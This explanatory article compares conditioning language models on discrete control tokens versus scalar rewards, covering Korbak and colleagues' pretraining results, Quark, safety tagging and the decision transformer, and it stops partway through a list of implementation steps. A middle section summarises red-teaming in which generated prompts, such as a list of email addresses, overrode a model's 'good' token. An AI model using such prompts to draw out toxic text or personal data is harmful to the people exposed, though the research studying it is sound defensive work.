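# Conditioning language models on scalar rewards and on discrete control tokens

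## How a language model is asked for text with a given score

To steer a language model with conditional training, developers score a large body of text, put each piece's score in front of it as a label, and train the model on the result. A user who wants good text then starts the prompt with the label for good text, and the model continues with text of that kind. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, scores text the model has generated and adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Designs for conditional training differ mostly in the label. Some developers use one special token for "good" and another for "bad", while others feed in the score itself, as a number or as written digits.

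### Language models, embeddings and rewards

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and at each position outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage x, written p(x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in it. Training raises the probability of the tokens that come next in the training text. To generate text, the model samples a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats.

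The network computes with vectors, so each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned list of numbers that enters the network in the token's place. *CTRL*, a language model from Salesforce Research (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 1,280 numbers.

A scalar reward is a single number that scores a piece of text, and a reward model is whatever assigns that score. The reward model can be a simple rule. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored Python code by the negative of its number of style errors per character. For offensive language, they used the negative of the probability of toxicity given by an existing classifier. Where no rule captures what people want, developers train a network on human judgements. *RRC* (2026) describes the usual network as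 a language model with one linear projection that turns its final hidden vector into a number.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained such a network on people's choices of the best of four continuations of a text. In the loss, the probability of choosing a continuation is exp(r) for that continuation divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four, where r is the network's score. They asked people for choices rather than scores because, in early experiments, people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores.

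The predicted human choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would fit the same data equally well. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by hand, giving rewards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text. A request for "0.95" therefore has no meaning without a specified reward model and scale. The human judgements are also noisy. On two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four options about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

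### What conditional training learns

In conditional training, the model still predicts the next token, but each text has a label c in front of it, so the model learns p(x | c), the probability of text x given the label. The average loss on texts with label c is lowest when the model's distribution given c matches the distribution of those texts. The loss doesn't favour good text over bad, so a model trained on texts labelled good and texts labelled bad learns to write both kinds, and the user selects one at generation time by choosing the label.

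Bayes' rule shows what that distribution looks like:

p(x | c) = p(x) × p(c | x) / p(c)

Here p(x) is how common the text is in the training data, p(c | x) is the chance that the scorer gives this text the label c, and p(c) is the share of all training text with that label. Since p(c) is the same for every x, p(x | c) is proportional to p(x) × p(c | x). Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the formula as updating a prior, the ordinary distribution of internet text, on evidence from the scorer. Conditioning on the label can only reweight the prior, so text with zero probability stays at zero, and two texts with an equal chance of earning the label keep the same probability ratio.

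Keskar and colleagues also used their model to infer where a text came from. Their labels named the source of a text, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum, so they could rank the likely sources of a passage by multiplying p(x | c) by a prior over sources. They gave every source equal weight in the prior because using each source's share of the data favoured the large sources too heavily.

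### "At least this much" and "exactly this much"

When a fixed rule assigns the labels, p(c | x) is either 1 or 0, and the rule determines which text conditioning keeps. Korbak and colleagues attach the "good" token to a sentence or line of code if its reward is at or above a threshold t, and the "bad" token otherwise. Conditioning on "good" removes all text that scored below t and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the label is the reward value itself, conditioning on r removes all text that did not score r, including text that scored higher. Both requests are often called "conditioning on high reward", although they select different text.

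Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent, a program that acts and collects rewards, to predict rewards and then choose actions that bring them. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), the agent instead takes the desired reward as an input. For any two moments in the agent's history, the reward it collected between them and the time that passed form a command. The agent learns by ordinary supervised training to output the actions it took when given that command. Every pair of moments supplies a command, so 1,000 steps of experience yield about half a million training examples. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a textbook version in which the user sets the reward input to its maximum when the agent has to act.

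The basic command, "get so much reward within so much time", specifies an exact reward. Schmidhuber adds a binary input named "morethan". When it is on, training pairs a stretch of behaviour with a fraction of the reward it earned, such as half, three quarters or seven eighths, so the network learns how to exceed a given reward. He observes that usually far more behaviours exceed a given reward than match it exactly.

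Either a number or a token can be used to request a threshold or an approximate value. A number can set a threshold if it comes with a flag like Schmidhuber's, and a token can stand for a narrow band of rewards. Still, a scheme with only two tokens amounts to a threshold, while a number without a flag requests an exact value. Thresholds are also used outside text. *Value as Memory* (2026) trains a robot controller on a binary input that is 1 when an action's estimated advantage, meaning how much better it does than the controller's usual behaviour, reaches a cut-off.

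### Four replies

Suppose a model can give only four replies to some prompt. The table lists how often the model gives each reply before any steering, the score of each reply, and what an ideal model would do under three methods.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | "Good" token, threshold 0.7 | Target reward 0.95 | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
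| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Average reward | | 0.445 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Only C and D clear the threshold. Their base probabilities add up to 0.3, so C gets 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, and D gets one third. D is the better reply but comes up half as often as C, because the token doesn't distinguish between replies above the threshold and so leaves their base ratio unchanged. A target reward of 0.95 gives only D, and a target of 0.5 would give only B. A "good" token with its threshold at 0.5 would instead give B half the time, C a third and D a sixth. A target of 0.9 is undefined, because no reply has that reward and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. What a real network would write for that target depends on how it interpolates between the rewards in its training data.

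Conditioning on a threshold also comes with a guarantee that conditioning on an exact score lacks. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) proves, for agents in general, that multiplying an existing policy by a suitable function of the advantage gives an expected return at least as high as before. A threshold multiplies by a step from 0 to 1, which never falls as the reward rises, so in the example it cannot lower the average reward. Conditioning on an exact score can raise or lower the average. If a user sets the target to 0.1, the model always produces A, and the average falls far below the 0.445 it had without conditioning. This is fine if the user wants a poor reply, but the target has to be chosen with some care.

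### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and the policy that does this best writes the single highest-scoring text every time. It would always give D in the example. Korbak calls this distribution collapse, and points to many text-generation tasks in which researchers saw fluency and variety fall during reward training.

The standard remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new model q is from the original p. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over text x that the new model writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. Ziegler and colleagues subtract β times this quantity from the average reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They explain that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model near the kind of text on which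 the reward model is reliable. In their style tasks, where they had asked people to judge only style, it also kept the writing coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this penalised objective has a closed form:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where R(x) is the reward and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out for language models and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats for agents, is short. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and the q above. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the policy is q itself.

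With β = 0.2, the factors exp(R/0.2) for A, B, C and D are about 1.6, 12, 55 and 116. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.66, 3.65, 10.9 and 11.6, and dividing by their sum of 26.8 gives the column in the table. B still has a probability of 14%, although it falls below the threshold. D is now more likely than C, which was not the case with the "good" token. The average reward of 0.81 is the lowest of the three methods, but so is the divergence from the base model, which is about 0.75 in natural-log units, against 1.20 for the "good" token and 2.30 for the target of 0.95. Subtracting 0.2 times the divergence from the average reward gives 0.66 for this method, 0.61 for the "good" token and 0.49 for the target of 0.95.

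All three columns come from multiplying p(x) by a function of the reward. The function is a step for the threshold, a spike for the target, and an exponential for penalised reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the exponential as the probability that a text earns a label meaning "optimal". If the scorer in the example assigned the "good" token at random, with probability exp((R − 1)/0.2), A would get it about 1% of the time, B 8%, C 37% and D 78%. Conditional training on those labels would learn exactly the reinforcement-learning column. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for a broad family of noisy labels: the KL-penalised optimum can be recovered by taking the original policy's log-probabilities and adding a weighted difference between the log-probabilities under a high label and those under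 a low one.

These statements describe ideal models, and training may stop well short of the ideal. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum directly in one test task. After two million practice continuations, their policies still received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, using an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping once the divergence reaches a limit. Korbak accepts that this kind of reinforcement learning amounts to conditioning in the limit, but he treats the claim that real trained models are best understood that way as a separate and stronger one.

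### Three ways to put the label in

The simplest label is a new token in the vocabulary. The developer adds one token for "good" and another for "bad", each with its own embedding, and training adjusts these embeddings along with the model's other weights. The network's architecture doesn't change. The model can distinguish as many grades of quality as there are label tokens.

A developer can also use a small learned function to turn the reward r into a vector the same size as a token embedding, which then occupies a token's position in the sequence. The simplest choice is a linear function, which multiplies r by one learned vector and adds another. This gives every real number a vector, including numbers that never occurred in training.

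The label can also be text. The developer writes the score in words and digits, and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles it like any other text. This requires no change to the model, but the tokenizer may split the score into several tokens.

CTRL's prompts combined a control token with ordinary text. Each training sequence began with a token for its source. In product reviews, this token was followed by the customer's star rating, written as text, so no reward model was involved. The model generated praise for an invented hair product when given the reviews token and "Rating: 5.0", and a complaint about a flimsy phone case when the rating was changed to "Rating: 1.0". *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used the same token with a high or low rating to get positive or negative text from CTRL as a baseline.

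### From control codes to the present dispute

This subject draws on both text generation and reinforcement learning. CTRL, a text generation model with 1.63 billion parameters released in September 2019, learned from labels that already came with its data. Schmidhuber's report, published that December, came from reinforcement learning and used reward as the label. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought the reward input to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, for games and simulated robots. Korbak and colleagues then applied conditional training to language models from the start of pretraining, citing CTRL as a forerunner and noting the similarity to the decision transformer. They converted the scalar reward for each sentence into one of two tokens.

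Giulio (2023), in *[Preprint] Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggested extending the method from "good" and "bad" to scalar rewards. He passed on a warning from James Chua, who was writing a software library for the purpose, that this would take some care with the tokenizer. In the example of the four replies, a single "good" token cannot express a preference for D over C, but a number can. A number can also specify a score that no training text reached. But a language model takes in symbols from a fixed list, and a real number is not one of them. The question is whether a scalar's finer control and wider range justify the difficulty of feeding it to the model.

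## The case for discrete control tokens

Korbak and colleagues reduced the numerical reward for each sentence or line of their training data to one of two tokens. Models trained with these tokens produced much less unwanted text than models trained without them, and did about as well on most tests of ability. This early experiment with control tokens in pretraining suggests that a language model can learn to write good text on request without receiving the reward's value.

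### Labelling every sentence or line

All the models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and started from random weights. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the right amount for that size according to published scaling laws. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. The reward for the first task came from a classifier called Detoxify, and the reward for the second was the negative of the number of personal items per character. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of documents, and the code from GitHub.

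Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences, or into lines for code, and gave each piece a "good" token if its reward reached the threshold t and a "bad" token otherwise. They found that labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better than using one label for a whole sequence, as CTRL had done.

They left the control token off a random 1% of sentences. One of their tests measured how much probability the model gives to text written by GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. That text has no control tokens, and they suspected that a model trained only on sentences with control tokens would give it less probability. Leaving out a few control tokens slightly improved the result on this test and made almost no difference to how much unwanted text the model produced.

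To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with a start-of-document marker followed by the "good" token. The model can also write control tokens itself, since they appear throughout its training data. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers therefore set the probability of both tokens to zero during sampling, so the initial "good" was the only control token for a sample of up to 128 tokens. For code, they blocked only "bad", so the model could write "good" before each new line, and they deleted these tokens afterwards.

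### Where to put the threshold

Korbak and colleagues tried several values of the threshold t, both for conditional training and for filtering, which removes low-scoring documents from the training data. With a higher t, fewer sentences get the "good" token. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each value, then picked the value that best combined low unwanted content with closeness to GPT-3.

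For personal information and for code, they kept a threshold of zero. Rewards on these tasks are never positive, so a sentence was "good" only if the detector found no personal information in it, and a line of code only if the detector found no style errors. For toxicity, they list a threshold of 0.00056. Toxicity rewards are never positive either, so this threshold presumably applies to the probability of toxicity, and a sentence counted as good if the classifier gave it at most a 0.056% chance of being toxic.

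These tasks suit a binary label unusually well. If "good" means "no errors", a finer scale could only distinguish between degrees of bad text, which nobody wants to request. A reward for helpfulness or good writing has no such maximum. In the example of the four replies, C and D both earned the "good" token although D was better, which can't happen when only a perfect score earns the token.

### Comparison with other uses of the reward

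The experiment compared conditional training with ordinary training and with four other methods that use the same rewards. Two of these four keep the reward's full numerical value but use it to weight the training loss. The table describes each method and gives its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which the researchers finetuned the pretrained models.

| Method | What it does with the reward | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
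|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Chooses the token in front of each sentence | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Drops documents whose average reward is below a threshold | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of the words in low-scoring sentences | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each sentence's log-probability in the objective by exp(R/β) | 58.2 | 70.1 |
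| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting a learned prediction of the reward | 66.0 | 72.7 |

A model with random weights scored 53.4 after the same finetuning, and OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 76.0. Conditional training therefore lowered GLUE scores slightly or not at all. The differences among the top methods in the last column are within the variation between runs.

The effect on unwanted text was much larger. The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. With conditional training, the score was still falling when training ended. No other method beat conditional training on both unwanted content and closeness to GPT-3 in any of the three tasks. Every other method was beaten on both in at least one task. Filtering produced code with fewer style errors than conditional training,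 but it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method on code and personal information.

The two regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and considerably weakened the model's general ability. They used the exact reward, yet did worse than control tokens, which carry one bit per sentence. This is weak evidence against reward conditioning, because the regression methods use the reward only to set how strongly each sentence counts in training. The model never receives the reward as an input and cannot generate text for a chosen reward.

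Other tests of ability gave mixed results. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. On HumanEval, where the model writes short programs that are then run, conditional training did worse than ordinary training and no better than filtering or either regression method. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. The code reward measured style, so the "good" token gave no direct information about whether a program works. Samples from the conditional models were also somewhat less varied, although the researchers saw no serious collapse.

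### Prompts written to cause failure

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models against an adversary. They had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, write prompts likely to draw out toxic text, personal information or badly styled code. Over ten rounds, they showed it examples from a growing pool of prompts, choosing the more successful ones more often. They still put the "good" token before each prompt given to the conditional models.

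After ten rounds, the average score for toxicity and personal information was up to ten times better with conditional training than with ordinary training. But the scores of all the models trained on rewards kept getting worse each round, with no sign of levelling off.

Conditional training did less well on the single worst prompts. For toxicity, the worst prompt found for the ordinary model gave an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. For personal information the order was reversed, with 0.036 for the ordinary model and 0.058 for the conditional one. The personal-information prompt was a list of five email addresses, which the model could easily continue with more. For code the scores were 0.41 and 0.71, but these include errors in the prompt as well as in the response. The "good" token lowers the average a great deal, but a prompt full of violations can override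 it.

### Adding the tokens to a trained model

Most developers start from an existing model, so it matters whether control tokens can be added later. Korbak and colleagues switched ordinary models to conditional training after 50% or 90% of their training. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model trained with control tokens from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model switched at 50% and 0.0023 for the one switched at 90%. The paper's text says the last score came from finetuning on 3.3 billion tokens, but its description of the set-up gives about 300 million. The paper also calls pretraining "two to three times more effective" than the short finetuning run, but the printed scores differ by a factor of about 1.8.

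The difference was greater under adversarial prompts. On the personal information task, the model trained with control tokens from the start took ten rounds of these prompts to perform as badly as a finetuned model did after one.

Adding new tokens also disturbs a trained model, because their embeddings are untrained and the rest of the network has never learned to respond to them. Korbak and colleagues set each new embedding to the mean of all existing embeddings plus a little random noise, so that it would start near values the network already handles. Ability and reward still dropped notably over the first 100 million tokens of finetuning. Those tokens make up about 6% of the longer finetuning run but a third of the shorter one, so part of the shorter run's disadvantage may come from the time spent recovering.

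The standard alternative at this stage is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues tried it too, but left out the results because these were not competitive with supervised finetuning. Their paper therefore doesn't show how control tokens compare with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

### One token for each fifth of the data

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had already made that comparison with more than two tokens. Its method starts from a trained language model and a set of prompts. It samples continuations, scores them, sorts them by reward and divides them into K groups of equal size. Each group, or quantile, gets its own token with a learned embedding. The model then trains on all the groups, with the matching token in front of each text and a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original. The researchers repeat the cycle several times, sampling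 with the highest group's token, which they also use at test time.

With K = 5, the toxicity data might fall into fifths, from most toxic to least toxic. Each token indicates which fifth of the pool a text belongs to, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed range of rewards.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 large and compared it with PPO, the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, which they also ran with a KL penalty. For toxicity, they sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity among them. For sentiment, they counted how many continuations of negative-toned prompts were positive. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

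| Model | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity, toxicity task | Positive continuations of negative prompts | Perplexity, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0% | 11.42 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 14.27 | 43.1% | 15.16 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 12.47 | 46.6% | 14.54 |

Quark beat PPO on every measure in the table, though often by a small margin. Both produced somewhat less fluent text than the original GPT-2 large. Human raters saw less of a difference in toxicity. On prompts like those used in training, they judged Quark's text less toxic 12% of the time and PPO's equally often. On prompts from a different dataset, they judged Quark's less toxic 15% of the time and PPO's 8%. CTRL, which uses fixed control codes, produced positive continuations of negative prompts only 18.9% of the time.

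The third task, reducing repetition, used eight quantiles and a smaller GPT-2. Quark alone raised the overall human rating from 1.96 to 2.77. Unlikelihood training, which penalises repeated words directly, scored slightly higher at 3.00, and combining the two methods raised the rating to 3.87. So a token label can also work alongside another training loss.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the lower quantiles were needed. Training only on the best quantile lowered the toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.115, but it raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and reduced the share of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that quantile. Conditional training lets the model learn grammar and facts from poor text without imitating that text when asked for better output. Using more quantiles also lowered toxicity but slightly reduced language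 quality.

### Wider use from 2023

Control tokens were soon used in larger models. Korbak and colleagues report that Google added them to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, and got good results on toxicity. If so, developers can get some of the benefit without scoring an entire corpus.

LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets and models, released its own version in May 2023. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, proposed putting descriptive tags and a short synopsis in front of each training text, and cited PaLM 2 as an example of the method. A language model produced the tags, which were ordinary words and so needed no new vocabulary. Despite the word "pretraining" in the title, LAION applied the method to existing models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters, and trained the two smaller ones on about two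 million labelled examples each, or around four billion tokens. Rallio argues that readable tags let users and auditors see what a developer has trained a model to do, which a private reward model doesn't. The post includes a toy example in which different tags produce a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot, but no measurements.

### A tag the model predicts

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to predict a control token that the user doesn't put in the prompt. The token was a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content", inserted into harmful passages at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never had the tag. As the model writes, the decoding program checks how likely the tag is to come next.

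The program keeps several possible continuations at once. At each step it extends them, discards the half with the highest probability of the tag, and keeps the most likely of the rest. Korbak and colleagues sample from p(x | c), the probability of text given the label. Maini and colleagues instead use the language model as its own classifier, with something close to p(c | x), the probability of the label given the text so far.

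Besides using the tag, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages as educational text and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. They tested the models on harmful requests after instruction tuning and further finetuning on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety training. A model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8% of the requests. The rewritten and added data lowered this to 20.0%, and the full method, including the tag, lowered it to about 8%.

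When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, the model complied with harmful requests about 30% of the time. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that control tokens work better when used from the start of pretraining. However, the model with the late tag also seems to have lacked the rewritten data, so the tag's timing can't account for the whole gap. Maini and colleagues also found that training only on the safest text made the model comply more often, 43.8% of the time, which is another reason to label bad text instead of deleting it.

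Some of the same researchers later tested when to introduce the recipe. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing it at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it and after 60%, with only safe text before that point. With the tag-based search, the earliest start gave the safest models in most tests, but starting at 20% or 60% gave better protection against automatically optimised attack strings. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% was often safer, though the timing made no noticeable difference against those attack strings.

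Starting safety training as early as possible is not always best. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that the search depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes a long time to build, but that early safety training may leave a model with shallow rules. The models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text and refusals, although the results did not improve steadily with the amount of this data.

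### Labels for quality and for content

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends labels beyond safety. It uses a language model to grade each document for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, turns the grades into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and puts the label in front of the document. The labels are ordinary text, so the paper supports using discrete levels more than it supports adding new tokens to the vocabulary.

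In one experiment, a model with 7.5 billion parameters was trained from scratch with labels on only the maths and code documents from selected sources. The labels raised its average over eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7. Its score rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but fell from 58.1 to 56.1 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. When a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens was trained further, the labels raised its score on the programming test HumanEval by 10.3 points but lowered its score on MBPP, another programming test, by 4.7 points.

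The gain seems to depend on using the label at test time. In a separate run, a model trained with labels but tested without them did about as well as one with ordinary training. Cui and colleagues also allowed the same labels in prompts to the ordinary models, so the prompt wording alone doesn't explain the improvement. Their results suggest that training with a coarse quality label can improve a model's abilities, whereas Korbak and colleagues had mainly shown that such a label need not harm them.

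In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended conditioning from one property to hundreds. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates another model's internal activity into many features, and grouped them into 844 units with plain-language descriptions. For each stretch of training text, the model received some units marked as present and others marked as absent. A user can steer towards or away from each unit.

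Their design responds to a weakness in ordinary prompting. Suppose text can have some property f, such as coming from Wikipedia or from Reddit. A model without labels has to infer f from the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The sum runs over the possible values of f. Whoever writes the context influences the last factor, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the model towards Reddit. If the developer supplies f separately, the last factor disappears. Castillo and colleagues pass the units through a separate encoder, whose output the main model can read but the text cannot alter. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model can be steered more strongly than comparable models can by prompting or direct changes to their activations, and that it resists adversarial prompts better. A smaller version also beat a model of the same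 size and training recipe without the separate encoder.

This supports discrete labels but casts doubt on putting them in the same sequence as the text, as Korbak and colleagues did. A separate channel should resist contexts like the list of email addresses that overrode the "good" token. Castillo and colleagues also warn that a small set of hand-picked labels commits the developer to certain properties in advance. If a new property matters later, the developer has to restart training. A single scalar reward has the same drawback.

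### Why use a token when a number is available

The practical argument for control tokens is that developers can add them and keep the same network, training loss, software and sampling code. In GPT-2 small, two tokens add 1,536 parameters to a model with 124 million. Scoring the data takes extra compute, but Korbak and colleagues point out that the reward model can be much smaller than the language model. They expect scoring to take little compute compared with pretraining.

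Each token also has its own freely learned vector. If a developer instead feeds in a number through a linear function, the vector for 0.5 always lies halfway between those for 0 and 1. Later layers could still treat 0.5 as something other than a midpoint, but they would have to learn to do so. With tokens, the vector for average text can lie anywhere. This is useful if average text and bad text differ from good text in different ways, for example because bad text is offensive and average text is merely dull.

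Tokens also make the scale of the reward less important. Quantiles depend only on the order of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 or taking a logarithm leaves every label the same. A threshold can be converted to the new scale. This matters because a reward model trained on human choices has no natural zero, and because rewards often bunch together. The toxicity threshold of 0.056% is near the bottom of a scale that runs to 100%, but the two tokens separate the text on either side of it as clearly as they would at any other threshold. One extreme reward can't dominate training either, since that text gets the same token as the rest of its group. Lu and colleagues use quantiles in place of the learned baseline that PPO uses to control variation in the reward.

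Discrete levels are also easy to remove because each has its own embedding, whereas a function that accepts any number has no separate entry to delete. Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the embeddings for the most toxic levels before releasing a model, so that users can't request them. They don't claim that this removes toxic behaviour completely.

Researchers who already have continuous scores often reduce them to coarse labels. In one version of their method, Cui and colleagues compared documents in pairs, calculated a continuous score for each, and sorted the scores into the same five labels. Castillo and colleagues had a numerical activation for every feature and recorded only whether it was above zero. These choices show that coarse labels are convenient and often sufficient, but neither team trained a matching model on the numbers, so we can't conclude that numbers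 would have done worse.

Using a separate vector for each level also has drawbacks. Each token learns only from the text in its own group, so more levels mean fewer examples for each. The vectors also have no built-in order, so with five levels the network has to learn from the data that level 4 belongs between levels 3 and 5, whereas a scalar input has that order from the start.

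## The case for feeding the reward in as a number

When the reward is a number, one learned function turns every score into a vector, so all the training text trains the same function instead of being divided between reward levels. This also lets a user ask for a score the developer never planned for. Reinforcement learning researchers have used this design since 2019, mainly for games and simulated robots, but few language models use it.

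### How the decision transformer takes in a reward

Chen and colleagues trained the decision transformer on recorded episodes, each a series of states (such as the image on a game screen), actions and rewards. For every step t they computed the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

R̂(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

They used future rewards because the model has to choose actions for what they will bring. The transformer receives the episode in this order:

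R̂(1), s(1), a(1), R̂(2), s(2), a(2), …

A learned linear layer turns the return-to-go from a number into a vector, which layer normalisation then rescales to zero mean and unit variance. States and actions each become one vector through their own layers, and a learned vector for the time step is added to all three. A GPT-type transformer takes in the last K steps as 3K vectors and predicts each action from everything up to the current state. The loss is computed only on the predicted actions.

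To use the model, a person sets the first return-to-go to the total reward they want. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received. If the target is 90 and the first action earns 10, the next return-to-go is 80, so the number keeps the meaning it had in training. Hugging Face added a version built on GPT-2 to its widely used library of transformer models. The example code sets a target of 3.6 on the normalised scale used in training, and divides each reward by the same scaling factor before subtracting it. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, a 2026 paper on decision transformers, describes the ideal result as a family of policies in one network, with one policy for each target return.

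Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading method for learning from recorded data. CQL learns to predict the return from each action and prefers actions with high predictions. The decision transformer did about as well as CQL on three of four Atari games but far worse on the fourth, Qbert, where it scored 15 against CQL's 104 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Over nine datasets of simulated walking and running, it averaged 74.7 against CQL's 63.9. The return it achieved also correlated strongly with the return requested.

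They also tried copying only the best tenth of the recorded data. This did as well as the decision transformer on the large robot datasets, but badly on the much smaller Atari datasets, where it scored 28.5 on Breakout against the decision transformer's 267.5. So when data are scarce, it is better to label all of them than to discard some, as Lu and colleagues found with quantile tokens. This supports conditional training in general, since neither comparison was between numbers and tokens.

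### Why text has nothing to count down

A language model also acts step by step. Each token it writes is an action, and the state is simply the text so far, as *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) sets out. But a reward model usually scores only the finished reply. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) gives the usual formula: the last token earns the reward model's score for the whole reply, and every earlier token earns zero. Adding up the remaining rewards therefore gives the same return-to-go at every token:

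R̂(1) = R̂(2) = … = R̂(T) = score of the whole reply

The model receives no reward while it is writing, so the program has nothing to subtract from the target return. Repeating the number before each token would add no information, and the model needs no separate state inputs because it already has the earlier tokens. The decision transformer's triples therefore shrink to one reward vector followed by ordinary text, which is conditional training with a number in place of the control token.

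An agent can use the countdown to see how much of its target is left, so losing it might hurt performance. In a relevant test, Chen and colleagues moved all of an episode's reward to its last step, which makes the return-to-go constant, as it is for text. The table gives scores for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on three datasets that differ in the quality of the recorded behaviour.

| Dataset | Decision transformer, ordinary rewards | Decision transformer, reward at the end | CQL, ordinary rewards | CQL, reward at the end |
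|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| Medium, replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 |

The decision transformer performed slightly worse, while CQL lost nearly all of its performance. The result comes from only one simulated robot, but it suggests that a constant target can be enough.

A countdown would become possible again if the scorer gave rewards throughout the text, such as one per sentence. The developer could then label each sentence with the sum of the rewards still to come. Korbak and colleagues scored every sentence, but their token describes only the sentence that follows it.

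### Adding the number to GPT-2

James Chua's library, conditionme, adds a scalar reward to the inputs of an existing language model. He announced it in the forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The library was then at an early stage and could train GPT-2 on text that already had scores. Chua wanted to save other researchers from having to change the model's inputs themselves.

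A five-token text with a reward of 0.8 illustrates the changes. The model's token embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, as in Chua's example and GPT-2 medium.

1. **Compute the reward vector.** The formula is e(r) = w r + b, where w and b are learned vectors of 1,024 numbers. For this text the result is 0.8w + b.
2. **Place it before the text.** The model looks up the five token embeddings as usual, which gives a table of 5 rows and 1,024 columns. The code adds e(r) as a new first row, making 6 rows. The number never passes through the tokenizer.
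3. **Lengthen the attention mask.** This is a list with a 1 for each position the model may use and a 0 for padding, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length. It grows from five entries to six, and the new entry has to be 1, or the model can't see the reward.
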